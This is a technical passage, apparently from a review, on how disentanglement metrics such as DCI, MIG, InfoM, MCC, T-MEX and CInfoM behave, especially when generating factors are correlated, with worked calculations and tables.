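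Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), who extended the framework in *DCI-ES*, scored the raw pixels of MPI3D, a set of photographs of a robot arm, as if they were a code. With a neural network as the probe, the pixels got a disentanglement of 0.22. With a random forest they got 0.84, more than twice the β-VAE's 0.39. The forest's score is high even though nobody would call a photograph a disentangled representation, probably because a few of the thousands of pixels helped it predict one factor and weren't needed for any other.

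In Carbonneau and colleagues' tests, even a code of random numbers scored more than 0.3 for both modularity and compactness with a lasso probe. The probe predicted nothing, but the lasso penalty still set some weights to zero and not others, and the scores measured that accidental pattern. DCI disentanglement therefore means little without the informativeness score.

DCI is also sensitive to tree depth. Hsu and colleagues computed it for three models with forests of different depths, and the scores changed so much that they warn that disentanglement and completeness can be overestimated if the depth isn't tuned for accuracy. Carbonneau and colleagues warn of the opposite error, that a badly tuned forest overfits and underestimates both, and I think both warnings can be right.

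A tree with a single split can use only one unit, which makes any factor look compact, while a tree deep enough to fit noise also splits on irrelevant units.

Ridgeway and Mozer preferred their own scores because they don't require a penalty strength or a tree depth. Hsu and colleagues add that fitting all units jointly is slow, and slower still for larger codes. Carbonneau and colleagues also found that DCI with a random forest took by far the most computation of the scores they tested, but they recommend it as the best all-round choice if the forest is tuned by cross-validation. The mutual information scores take less computation and are a reasonable alternative when the factors are independent, but DCI's slow joint fit allows it to disregard a unit that is informative only because the factors are correlated.

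### Three measures of explicitness

Informativeness also depends on the probe, since a powerful probe can extract information that a simple one can't. Explicitness scores use this dependence deliberately, and they come in three main versions.

Ridgeway and Mozer train a logistic regression, a linear classifier, for each value of each factor. It uses the whole code to separate pictures with that value from all others. They record the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random picture with the value above a random picture without it. The explicitness score is the mean AUC over all values and factors, and 0.5 is chance level.

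Under this definition, an ordered factor can score below 1 even when a single unit encodes it exactly. If one unit holds the size as 0, 1 or 2, a linear classifier can separate the small objects from the rest, and likewise the large ones, but no single threshold separates the medium ones. The AUCs for small, medium and large are 1, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.83.

**Usable information.** Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's definition, the messages carry full information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them. To someone who can't decrypt them they are useless. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the observer may use, and define uncertainty as the lowest average loss that any of them achieves:

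$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

The *predictive V-information* is the reduction in this uncertainty once the predictor receives *X*:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor. With a restricted $\mathcal V$, however, $X$ can carry a different amount of usable information about $Y$ than $Y$ does about $X$, and processing can increase usable information, as when a message is decrypted. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to neural representations, where a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information with a variable but little usable information about it.

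*InfoE*, Hsu and colleagues' explicitness score, is the V-information from the whole code to each factor, divided by $H_{\mathcal V}(s_i\mid\varnothing)$ and averaged over factors. They allow only linear models, using logistic regression for discrete factors and linear regression for continuous ones. For a continuous factor, the normalized V-information equals $R^2$, the share of variance explained.

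InfoE differs from mutual information on the packed code *s* + 2*c*, whose single unit carries a full bit about each factor. Logistic regression can use the whole bit about colour but only 0.15 bits about size, so InfoE is 0.58. The rotated code scores a perfect 1 because a linear probe can undo the mixing.

Hsu and colleagues fit these models without regularization and measure the loss on the same data. That is harmless with 10,000 pictures and the 12 to 18 units in their models. With thousands of units, a linear probe could fit noise, which would make InfoE too high.

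**The loss–capacity curve.** Instead of fixing one class of predictor, Eastwood and colleagues train a series of probes with increasing *capacity*, such as deeper trees or wider networks, and plot the test loss against capacity. Their explicitness score, E, depends on the area between this curve and the lowest loss that the code ever reaches:

$$E = 1-\frac{\text{area}}{\frac12(\kappa_T-\kappa_1)(\ell^b-\ell^*)}$$

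Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_T$ are the smallest and largest capacities, $\ell^b$ is the loss of a baseline that doesn't use the code, and $\ell^*$ is the best possible loss. Suppose the baseline loss is 1, the best possible loss is 0, and probes with capacities 0, 1 and 2 reach losses of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The area is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and the denominator is 1, so E is 0.5. E is 1 when the simplest probe does as well as any larger one.

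E measures how easy the information is to use, regardless of how much there is. Factor labels with added noise got 0.99 on MPI3D, although their informativeness was only 0.89. A code with the same output for every picture would get a perfect 1 from E but 0 from InfoE. E would be 1 because the code's loss never improves with capacity, so the area is zero.

The result also depends on the type of probe. Linearly mixed labels got an E of 1.0 with neural networks, which begin with a linear probe, but 0.72 with random forests, which apply thresholds to single units and so undo a mixture inefficiently. Larger codes also tend to score higher. When Eastwood and colleagues increased an autoencoder's code from 10 to 500 units, E rose from 0.72 to 0.93 while informativeness barely changed. They therefore also report the size of the code, the S in DCI-ES.

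In their test on 30 trained codes, E correlated at 0.96 with the performance of linear probes on new tasks, far more strongly than disentanglement or completeness did. The tasks were to predict weighted sums of the factors and whether a factor was above its median. These targets are so close to the factors themselves that a high correlation is not surprising.

### What perfect scores imply

Eastwood and colleagues also proved what certain combinations of perfect scores imply about the code. The results for disentanglement and completeness require as many units as factors, and those for explicitness require that the simplest probe be linear.

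| Scores equal to 1 | What the code contains |
|---|---|
| Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness, explicitness | The factors themselves, up to their order and signs |
| Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness | One unit per factor, each an invertible function of its factor |
| Informativeness, explicitness | An invertible linear mixture of the factors |

The signs-only result assumes factors and units are scaled to the same variance. The rotated code is an example of the last row.

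A nonlinear probe must also be a smooth, invertible function, and a unit's importance must be zero exactly when the probe doesn't use the unit. Neural networks have no built-in importances, so Eastwood and colleagues use SAGE, which estimates each unit's average contribution to accuracy. A unit that helps on some pictures and hurts on others can have an average contribution of zero even though the probe uses it. Gini importance, which they use with random forests, avoids this problem, but a random forest isn't invertible. So none of the nonlinear probes in their experiments is guaranteed to meet all the conditions.

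If the conditions hold and the factors are independent, deleting a factor's unit should remove that factor from the code in the cases in the first two rows of the table, since no other unit carries it. But the proofs cover only scores of exactly 1, so they don't bound how much of the factor could remain in other units at a score of 0.95. They also don't cover codes with spare units, such as the three-unit code with its hidden copy of the size.

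### How far the scores agree

The best-known comparison is *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, for which Francesco Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models on eight image datasets. Most scores ranked the models similarly on dSprites and two of its variants, but less similarly on the other datasets. Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score clearly disagreed with the rest. MIG and DCI disentanglement were one of the pairs that agreed most, which is odd because MIG measures compactness.

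To find out why, Locatello and colleagues separated each score into its table and the formula that reduces the table to a number, then paired the tables with different formulas. When they applied all the formulas to the same table, MIG's formula agreed more with DCI completeness and less with DCI disentanglement, as the definitions suggest. When they kept the formula and changed the table, the ranking of the models generally changed. They recommend applying DCI's formula to importances from boosted trees or to mutual information, and ideally to both. Their boosted trees used the default settings of a standard library, so the depth problem may have affected these results.

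Two of their models for Shapes3D look about equally disentangled when one varies each unit and inspects the pictures, but MIG and DCI disentanglement rank them in opposite orders. The first model has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, and the second has 0.33 and 0.94.

Hsu and colleagues later compared their InfoM, InfoE and InfoC with the matching DCI scores. The rank correlations were 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. The scores therefore often order models alike, but the values can be far apart, as on Shapes3D:

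| Model | InfoM | DCI disentanglement | InfoC | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Quantized-latent autoencoder | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The β-TCVAE is the most compact model according to InfoC, but only the third most compact according to DCI.

The difference between the formulas could alone explain much of the plain autoencoder's gap between 0.41 and 0.11. On Shapes3D, which has six factors, a unit with 51% of its information on one factor and the rest spread evenly over the other five gets 0.41 from InfoM's formula and 0.17 from DCI's. If the rest were all on one other factor, InfoM's formula would still give 0.41, but DCI's would give 0.61. A value of 0.4 on one scale therefore has no fixed equivalent on the other, even when the factors are independent.

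## How correlated factors change the scores

When factors are correlated, a code with one unit for every factor may get a low score, and a code that mixes the factors may get a high one. Both errors can occur with only two binary factors.

### A perfect code with a poor score

Suppose the factors $s_1$ and $s_2$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they agree in 90% of the pictures. Unit 1 equals $s_1$ and unit 2 equals $s_2$, so the code is perfect.

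Anyone who knows $s_1$ can guess $s_2$ and will be wrong one time in ten. The remaining uncertainty is the entropy of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, 0.47 bits, so the factors share

$$I(s_1;s_2)=1-0.47=0.53\ \text{bits}.$$

Unit 1 is a copy of $s_1$, so it carries 1 bit about $s_1$ and 0.53 bits about $s_2$. Unit 2 carries the same amounts the other way round. The scores follow directly:

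$$\text{MIG}=1-0.53=0.47$$

$$\text{Modularity score}=1-0.53^2=0.72$$

$$\text{InfoM}=\frac{\frac{1}{1.53}-\frac12}{1-\frac12}=0.31$$

With independent factors, the same code would get 1 from all three. The scores fall further as the factors agree more often:

| Agreement | Shared bits | MIG | Modularity score | InfoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
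| 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

InfoM suffers most, and it gets worse with more factors. If every pair among $K$ one-bit factors shares $m$ bits, a perfect code has a MIG of $1-m$ and a modularity score of $1-m^2$, however many factors there are. Its InfoM is

$$\frac{1-m}{1+(K-1)m}$$

For ten factors that agree pairwise 90% of the time, InfoM is only 0.08. It counts every small entry in a column in full, and here those entries come from correlations in the data rather than from the units.

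Deleting unit 1 would leave $s_2$ fully readable from unit 2, although an engineer who took the 0.31 at face value would expect the deletion to damage $s_2$.

### Why real DCI probes fall short of the ideal

DCI disentanglement can avoid this error, since an ideal probe for $s_2$ does not use unit 1. The score is then 1 at any level of agreement below 100%.

Real probes can be far from this ideal. In a random forest where each split may use only one randomly chosen unit, half of the trees for $s_2$ start with unit 1, which classifies 90% of the pictures correctly. In those trees, the first split removes 64% of the impurity that Gini importance measures, which leaves only 36% for unit 2. Over all trees, unit 1 receives 32% of the importance for a factor it doesn't encode, and the DCI disentanglement of this perfect code is 0.10. With independent factors, the same forest would give the code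 a score of 1.

Noise similarly lowers the score when the probe is linear. Suppose each unit holds its factor plus random noise with a quarter of the factor's variance. This is realistic, because the latent dimensions of a variational autoencoder are noisy by design. As in the earlier example with a noisy colour unit, the best linear probe for $s_2$ then also uses unit 1. At 90% agreement, unit 1 gets about 25% of the importance and the score drops to 0.19. Even noise with 1% of the factor's variance lowers it to 0.85. Each unit still responds to only one factor, and with independent factors the score would be 1 at any noise level.

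A low DCI score on correlated data can therefore come from mixed units, noisy units or the forest's settings. The last cause is easy to check by letting the forest choose from all units at every split.

### A mixed code with a good score

Giving a mixed code a good score is the more dangerous error for deletion. The rotated code, whose units encode $s_1+s_2$ and $s_1-s_2$, has a MIG of 0 when the factors are independent.

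At 90% agreement, the sum is 0 or 2 in nine pictures out of ten, and either value determines both factors. The sum therefore carries 0.9 bits about each factor. The difference is 0 in those same pictures and carries only 0.1 bits about each. The gap of 0.8 for both factors gives the rotated code a MIG of 0.80, compared with 0.47 for the perfect code. The rotated code has the higher MIG whenever the factors agree more than about 83% of the time.

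This error does not affect the modularity scores. Each unit carries the same amount of information about both factors, so the modularity score, InfoM, and DCI disentanglement with a linear probe are all 0.

Networks trained on correlated data tend to learn codes of just this kind. Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models in 2021, of which 2,880 were unsupervised variational autoencoders of six types. In each dataset they correlated one pair of factors by making some combinations rarer than others. Suppose both factors run from 0 to 1 and $d$ is the difference between their values in a picture. The probability of drawing that picture for training was then proportional to

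$$e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Most pictures therefore lie in a band along the diagonal, where both factors rise together. The width of the band, as a fraction of the factors' range, is set by $\sigma$, so a smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. The other factors remain independent.

In one version of Shapes3D, object size was correlated with azimuth, the horizontal viewing angle. With $\sigma$ at 0.2 or 0.4, the models typically had one unit that varied along the diagonal, where size and angle change together, and another that varied along the direction across it. These units correspond to the sum and the difference in the rotated code.

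Träuble and colleagues also proved that a disentangled model can't fit correlated data as well as the best model that mixes the factors. A standard variational autoencoder assumes that its latent dimensions are independent. If one dimension encoded size and another encoded angle, the model would generate pairings of the two that rarely occur in the training data. The sum and difference of the factors suit the assumption better because they are uncorrelated even when the factors themselves are correlated.

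To measure how mixed a pair of factors is, the team used a *pairwise entanglement* score. They used boosted trees to estimate how important each unit is for each factor, linked every factor to every unit, and removed the links in order of importance, weakest first. The score is the highest importance threshold at which the two factors are still connected through shared units, so a higher score means more mixing.

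| Pair of factors | $\sigma=0.2$ | $\sigma=0.4$ | $\sigma=0.7$ | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and azimuth | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D: median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites: median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
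| MPI3D: median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D but small on the other two datasets. It also depends on the table used to compute the score. When the table contains mutual information instead of the trees' importances, the value for the Shapes3D pair rises only from 0.17 to 0.28.

Correlation can mislead a probe, but two other results suggest that the 0.38 comes from the models and not from the trees. Changing one of the mixed units visibly changed both the size and the angle in the generated pictures. Also, many of the models that the team trained on pairs of pictures differing in one factor got a perfect DCI score despite the correlation. The mixing is partly reversible. With 100 labelled pictures, a linear regression from the two mixed units to the two factors reduced the pairwise score from 0.38 to 0.17.

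### How an average hides one bad pair

Of the 180 models trained on Shapes3D at the strongest correlation, the one with the best DCI score still mixed size and azimuth in two of its units. The DCI score is an average over the whole code, so it also reflects the other four factors, which the model separated well.

We can calculate the size of this effect in an example with six one-bit factors. Two of the factors agree 90% of the time, and the other four are independent of everything else. Four units encode the independent factors perfectly. The remaining two units either each copy one of the correlated factors or hold the pair's sum and difference. The DCI values assume an ideal linear probe.

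| Factors scored | Code for the pair | MIG | Modularity score | InfoM | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated pair only | perfect | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Correlated pair only | rotated | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All six | perfect | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| All six | rotated | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

When two units mix the correlated pair of factors, DCI computed on that pair alone drops from 1 to 0. Computed over all six factors, it drops only to 0.87. The smaller drop is largely because the other four units still encode one factor each, but also because a unit split evenly between two factors scores 0.61 when the formula includes six factors, instead of 0 when it includes only two.

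In their appendix, Träuble and colleagues show the same problem in trained models. When they computed the standard scores over all factors, none had a clear trend with the strength of the correlation, on either correlated or uncorrelated samples. When they included only the two correlated factors, DCI tracked the mixing, while the other scores showed a weak trend or none.

This casts doubt on earlier evidence from Chen and colleagues, who used MIG to argue that their β-TCVAE can disentangle correlated factors in face images. On Shapes3D, the β-TCVAE's pairwise entanglement for size and azimuth rose from 0.05 with independent factors to 0.41 at the strongest correlation, slightly above the average for the six types of model.

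Researchers still report averages over all factors for correlated data. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports that its method, trained on Shapes3D, had a DCI score of 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs of factors at $\sigma=0.1$. The paper presents this as robust disentanglement. But one completely mixed pair would lower an otherwise perfect score by only 0.13, and the drop of 0.04 is well within the spread between training runs. The result for three pairs is somewhat stronger evidence because, if those pairs cover all six factors, mixing every pair completely would lower even an otherwise perfect score to 0.61. Separate scores for each correlated pair would show more directly whether the method disentangles them.

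### Tests that change only the correlation

When researchers train a new model for each level of correlation, the code changes along with the data. Joshi and colleagues instead constructed two fixed codes, so any change in a score had to come from the correlation. One was a perfect code with a rescaled copy of each factor, and the other was a linear mixture from which one could still recover every factor. They computed the scores on normally distributed factors with the same correlation between every pair, usually drawing 1,000 samples at a time.

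**MIG** fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 for the perfect code as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99. This matches the binary example. Two normally distributed factors with correlation $\rho$ share $-\frac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$ bits, which is 2.8 bits at 0.99. The MIG of 0.8 at zero correlation is a separate error that probably comes from estimating mutual information.

**DCI disentanglement** separated the perfect and mixed codes better. The perfect code's score dropped systematically when one factor was an exact function of another, and it varied somewhat with the sign of the correlation when there were few factors. The mixed code scored close to zero even with moderate mixing. That score is correct if the question is whether single units encode single factors, but Joshi and colleagues count it as a false negative because the mixed code has lost no information.

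**InfoM**, the modularity part of Hsu and colleagues' InfoMEC scores, showed the same pattern as DCI for the mixed code, but with lower scores. It gave no score in the tests with two factors. Like MIG and DCI, it needed roughly 500 samples or more to be reliable.

The *mean correlation coefficient* (**MCC**) failed in the opposite direction. It matches each factor with a different unit to maximize the average absolute correlation within the pairs. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, it reached 0.97 for a mixed code. They also reviewed 62 papers on recovering hidden variables and found that 25 relied on MCC, more than on any other score.

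To see why, suppose one unit holds $s_1+\varepsilon s_2$ and the other holds $\varepsilon s_1+s_2$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The correlation between each factor and its matched unit is

$$\frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.98 when their correlation is 0.8, as in the 90% example. With the same mixing, the MCC tends to 1 as $\rho$ approaches 1, because the two factors become almost the same variable and nearly any mixture of them correlates strongly with both. At a correlation of 0.8, the MCC is 0.95 even if both units encode only the sum $s_1+s_2$, which doesn't determine which factor is 1 when they differ.

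The limit that Joshi and colleagues state for linear mixtures in general has exceptions. In the rotated code, the weights of the second unit cancel, so that unit correlates less with either factor as the factors become more correlated. The MCC of the rotated code falls from 0.71 for independent factors to 0.63 at a correlation of 0.8. Correlation can therefore raise or lower the MCC of a mixed code, depending on the mixture.

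Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$ for correlated factors, which stayed stable in their tests. But $R^2$ measures explicitness, not whether single units encode single factors, so the rotated code gets a perfect 1.

Correlation affects explicitness too. When Joshi and colleagues dropped some factors from the code, the probe partly predicted them from the correlated factors that remained. In the 90% example, a code with only unit 1 explains 64% of the variance of $s_2$. Its average $R^2$ is 0.82, although it doesn't encode $s_2$.

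### Scoring on decorrelated samples

A common way to avoid distorted scores is to train the model on correlated data but compute the scores on samples in which the factors are independent. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) do this in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, which studies methods that search a trained network for directions that match human concepts. They rely mainly on DCI because it was the score that detected the mixing of the two correlated factors in Träuble and colleagues' experiments.

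When the test samples are uncorrelated, a change in the score reflects a change in the code. Leemann and colleagues gradually increased the correlation between floor colour and background colour in the Shapes3D training data. The DCI score of a β-VAE held up at low correlations and began to fall above 0.5. Since the test samples were uncorrelated throughout, the model must have got worse at separating the factors.

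On decorrelated samples, the perfect code in the six-factor example gets 1 from all four scores. The rotated pair, scored alone, gets 0 from all four. But over all six factors, the rotated code gets a MIG of 0.67, a modularity score of 0.93, an InfoM of 0.80 and a DCI of 0.87. Decorrelation thus corrects the unfairly low scores, but the average can still hide a bad pair, so one also has to score the correlated factors separately.

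Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, go further by using three test sets: one with the same correlations as the training data, one with none, and one with the correlations reversed. The reversed set makes a hidden dependence more obvious. If a unit that supposedly holds $s_1$ is really a copy of $s_2$, it predicts $s_1$ correctly in 90% of the samples with the original correlations, 50% of the decorrelated ones and 10% of the reversed ones. On the decorrelated set, they report mutual information, which measures redundant information, and DCI informativeness, which measures prediction error. Neither score shows whether single units are modular.

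Decorrelated scoring requires labels for the factors and a way to obtain enough examples of every combination of their values. This is easy with Shapes3D, which contains a picture for each combination. The training sample alone would not be enough. At $\sigma=0.2$, it would almost never contain a picture with the largest size and the smallest azimuth, which is about four millionths as likely as one on the diagonal.

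With natural data, the usual options are to discard common combinations or to give rare ones more weight. Both make the estimates less precise. Suppose there are 10,000 pictures and the two factors agree in 90% of them. The factors differ in only 1,000 pictures, so a balanced subset has 2,000. Reweighting all 10,000 gives estimates about as precise as 3,600 independent samples would. At 99% agreement, the balanced subset shrinks to 200 pictures, and reweighting is equivalent to about 400 independent samples. With 200 pictures, 20 bins and a binary factor, chance adds about 0.07 bits to each estimate of mutual information.

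Several correlated pairs make the problem much worse. If the data contain five separate pairs of factors, and the two factors in each pair agree 90% of the time, reweighting reduces 10,000 pictures to the equivalent of about 60.

These requirements limit where researchers can use the remedy. Leemann and colleagues could not compute DCI for their bird photographs, which have no known generating factors, so they compared the discovered concepts with human annotations. Hu and Chen give decorrelated scores for three image datasets in which they introduced the correlations themselves. For sensor recordings of human activity, where the correlations are natural, they tested how well the model predicts the activities of people it was not trained on.

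The network must also behave normally on combinations that were rare or absent during training. Otherwise, a low score may only show that it handles unfamiliar inputs poorly. Träuble and colleagues tested a model on pictures with combinations of size and azimuth that were absent from its training data. Its code extended the pattern of the familiar pictures in a regular way, and it reconstructed the new ones correctly. But these were simple images of geometric shapes, and a large language model might respond less predictably to text unlike anything in its training data.

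### Testing for dependence on correlated data

Another approach keeps the correlated samples and asks whether a unit depends on a factor once one knows the other factors. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, turn this question into a score for data whose factors influence one another. They call it *test-based measurement exclusivity*, or T-MEX, and compute it as follows:

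1. Write down which factors each unit should depend on, as a table of zeros and ones.
2. For every unit and factor, run a statistical test of whether the two are independent given all the other factors.
3. Make a second table with a 1 wherever the test rejects independence.
4. Count the entries in which the two tables differ. A perfect match gives 0.

In the 90% example, unit 1 carries 0.53 bits about $s_2$, but no further information about it once $s_1$ is known. An error-free test therefore gives the perfect code a T-MEX of 0. In the rotated code, both units still depend on each factor when the other factor is known. The test finds two unwanted dependences, so the T-MEX is 2.

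Joshi and colleagues credit Yao and colleagues with showing that some established scores produce false positives when factors are statistically related, so codes that should fail can pass. In their own tests, Joshi and colleagues rescaled T-MEX so that 1 is best, and it stayed close to 1 for the perfect code at every level of correlation.

The tests can also raise false alarms about a good code, and Yao and colleagues calculate how many to expect. Let there be $N$ factors and $M$ units, with $L$ ones in the table of intended dependences. If each test wrongly rejects independence with probability at most $\alpha$ and detects a real dependence with probability at least $\beta$, a code that matches the table has an expected score of at most

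$$\alpha(MN-L)+(1-\beta)L$$

With ten factors, ten units, $\alpha=0.05$ and tests that never miss a real dependence, the expected T-MEX of a perfect code is 4.5, so a score of 4 is compatible with a perfect code. This calculation assumes a separate sample for each test. If all tests share one sample, Yao and colleagues recommend a standard correction for multiple testing.

Strong correlation still makes these tests harder. At 99% agreement, only 1% of the pictures can show whether unit 1 responds to $s_1$ or to $s_2$. With so few such pictures, a test may miss a real dependence and pass a mixed unit.

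T-MEX also discards the size of each dependence. With enough data, its test will detect a unit that carries a hundredth of a bit about the wrong factor, and that unit adds 1 to the count, just as a unit that carries a full bit does. The difference matters a great deal for deletion, which is a reason to measure the remaining information in bits, as CInfoM does.

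## Conditioning on the other factors

*CInfoM* (conditional information-theoretic modularity) is based on how many bits of information a unit carries about a factor once the other factors are known. Dorrell and colleagues designed it for their experiments on which datasets make networks modular.

### How the score works

Write $s$ for all the factors together and $s_{-i}$ for all of them except factor *i*. The calculation for unit *j* is:

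1. Estimate $I(z_j;s)$, the information the unit carries about all the factors jointly.
2. Estimate $I(z_j;s_{-i})$, the information it carries about the others without factor *i*.
3. Subtract. The difference is the information the unit carries about factor *i* given all the others:

$$I(z_j;s_i\mid s_{-i})=I(z_j;s)-I(z_j;s_{-i})$$

4. Divide by $H(s_i\mid s_{-i})$, the uncertainty about factor *i* that remains when the others are known. The result, $C_{ij}$, lies between 0 and 1.
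5. Reduce the table to one number as InfoM does, from the ratio of each column's largest entry to its sum:

$$\text{CInfoM}=\frac{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j}\frac{\max_i C_{ij}}{\sum_i C_{ij}}-\frac{1}{K}}{1-\frac{1}{K}}$$

When the two binary factors agree in 90% of the pictures, a unit that copies $s_1$ carries 1 bit about the pair and 0.53 bits about $s_2$ alone. The difference, 0.47 bits, is all the uncertainty about $s_1$ that remains once $s_2$ is known, so the normalized entry for $s_1$ is 1. The entry for $s_2$ is 0, because the unit carries 1 bit about the pair and 1 bit about $s_1$ alone.

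| Unit | Bits about both factors | Bits about $s_1$ given $s_2$ | Bits about $s_2$ given $s_1$ | Normalized entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1, 0 |
| $s_2$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0, 1 |
| $s_1+s_2$ | 1.37 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1, 1 |
| $s_1-s_2$ | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1, 1 |

The perfect code now scores 1, up from 0.31 with InfoM, and the rotated code scores 0. With exact estimates, both scores stay the same at any level of agreement below 100%.

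Noise in the units also leaves the ratio at 1, as long as the noise is independent of the factors. It lowers the entry for $s_1$, but a noisy copy of $s_1$ adds no information about $s_2$ once $s_1$ is known. DCI with a linear probe gave a code of this kind a score of 0.19.

A score of 1 means that each unit responds to one factor, but deleting that unit may not erase the factor. If an engineer deletes unit 1 from the perfect code, unit 2 still predicts $s_1$ correctly in 90% of the pictures. Conditioning is meant to exclude this shared information from the score.

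### The linear version

Sometimes a network can't use everything a unit carries. If its training task is to report the factors through a linear layer, information in a nonlinear form is useless to it. For such networks, Dorrell and colleagues replace mutual information with the usable information of Xu and colleagues and allow only linear predictors:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(z_j\to s_i\mid s_{-i})=H_{\mathcal V}(s)-H_{\mathcal V}(s\mid z_j)-H_{\mathcal V}(s_{-i})+H_{\mathcal V}(s_{-i}\mid z_j)$$

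They divide this by $H_{\mathcal V}(s_i\mid s_{-i})$ and then proceed as before. The ordinary version is still the right one for testing whether a unit depends on a factor in any way.

With independent size and colour, the packed unit *s* + 2*c* has an ordinary CInfoM of 0 because it determines both factors. Logistic regression can extract the full bit about colour from it but only 0.15 bits about size, so its linear score is 0.73. A network with a linear output layer does use this unit mainly for colour.

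The linear version has a problem when factors are correlated. If a separate regression predicts each factor, the losses add, so every term except factor *i*'s cancels in the subtraction. This leaves the plain usable information, with no conditioning, and the perfect code at 90% agreement again scores 0.31. Predicting the combination of factor values as a single four-class variable restores the score of 1. But on the packed unit, the four-class regression recovers 2 bits, and subtracting the 0.15 for size leaves 1.85 bits about colour, whose entropy is only 1 bit. The subtraction relies on a chain rule that holds for ordinary mutual information but not, in general, for restricted predictors. Dorrell and colleagues describe their fits only as logistic or linear regression, so anyone who reimplements the score should check how it treats the factors jointly.

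### What conditioning removes and what it adds

Conditioning does more than subtract the effect of correlation, as *partial information decomposition* helps show. This framework, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that two variables carry about a third into parts. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) explains two of these parts with a pair of letters. If both letters contain the same message, the information is *redundant*. If one letter is in cipher and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is *synergistic*, because neither letter reveals the message alone. Information that only one of the letters provides is *unique*.

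Here the two variables are the factors and the third is the unit. With $R$ for redundant, $U_1$ and $U_2$ for unique and $S$ for synergistic information,

$$I(z;s_1)=R+U_1$$

$$I(z;s_2)=R+U_2$$

$$I(z;s_1,s_2)=R+U_1+U_2+S$$

Subtracting the second line from the third gives

$$I(z;s_1\mid s_2)=U_1+S$$

InfoM's entries therefore contain redundant and unique information, while CInfoM's contain unique and synergistic information. With more than two, the same holds if one treats all the other factors as a single variable.

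For the unit that copies $s_1$ at 90% agreement, the information consists of 0.53 redundant bits and 0.47 bits unique to $s_1$. Conditioning removes the 0.53 redundant bits that made InfoM too low.

The synergy matters for a unit that computes the *exclusive-or* of two independent bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Knowing one bit doesn't help predict whether the other matches it, so the unit carries zero information about each factor separately. Its column in the plain table is all zeros, InfoM's ratio is 0/0, and a researcher would probably discard the unit as inactive. But once $s_2$ is known, the unit determines $s_1$, and vice versa. Both normalized entries are therefore 1 and the CInfoM is 0, which correctly marks the unit as mixed.

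The same calculation detects the hidden copy in the earlier three-unit code, whose third unit is the exclusive-or of size and colour. CInfoM gives that code a score of 0.67, whereas MIG and InfoC give it a perfect 1.

CInfoM can't find every hidden copy, however. Suppose one extra unit holds a random bit that has no label, and another holds the exclusive-or of that bit and the size. Each unit alone carries no information about any factor, even after conditioning on the others, but the two together reveal the size. Measuring units one at a time therefore can't detect this copy, with or without conditioning.

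The three equations have four unknowns, so they don't determine the individual parts. For a unit that holds the sum of two independent bits, the redundant part could be anything from 0 to 0.5 bits. For the packed unit, Williams and Beer's own measure gives one bit of redundancy between two independent factors, which critics considered absurd. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the problem and find no consensus. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved that no definition can have all three of these properties of ordinary information: parts that are never negative, a chain rule, and values that don't change when one relabels the data.

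CInfoM avoids this dispute because it uses only the sum $U_1+S$, which ordinary mutual information determines. But an entry therefore doesn't show how much of it is synergy. The packed unit and the exclusive-or unit have the same two entries, although the packed unit reveals each factor on its own and the exclusive-or unit reveals neither on its own.

### When little uncertainty remains

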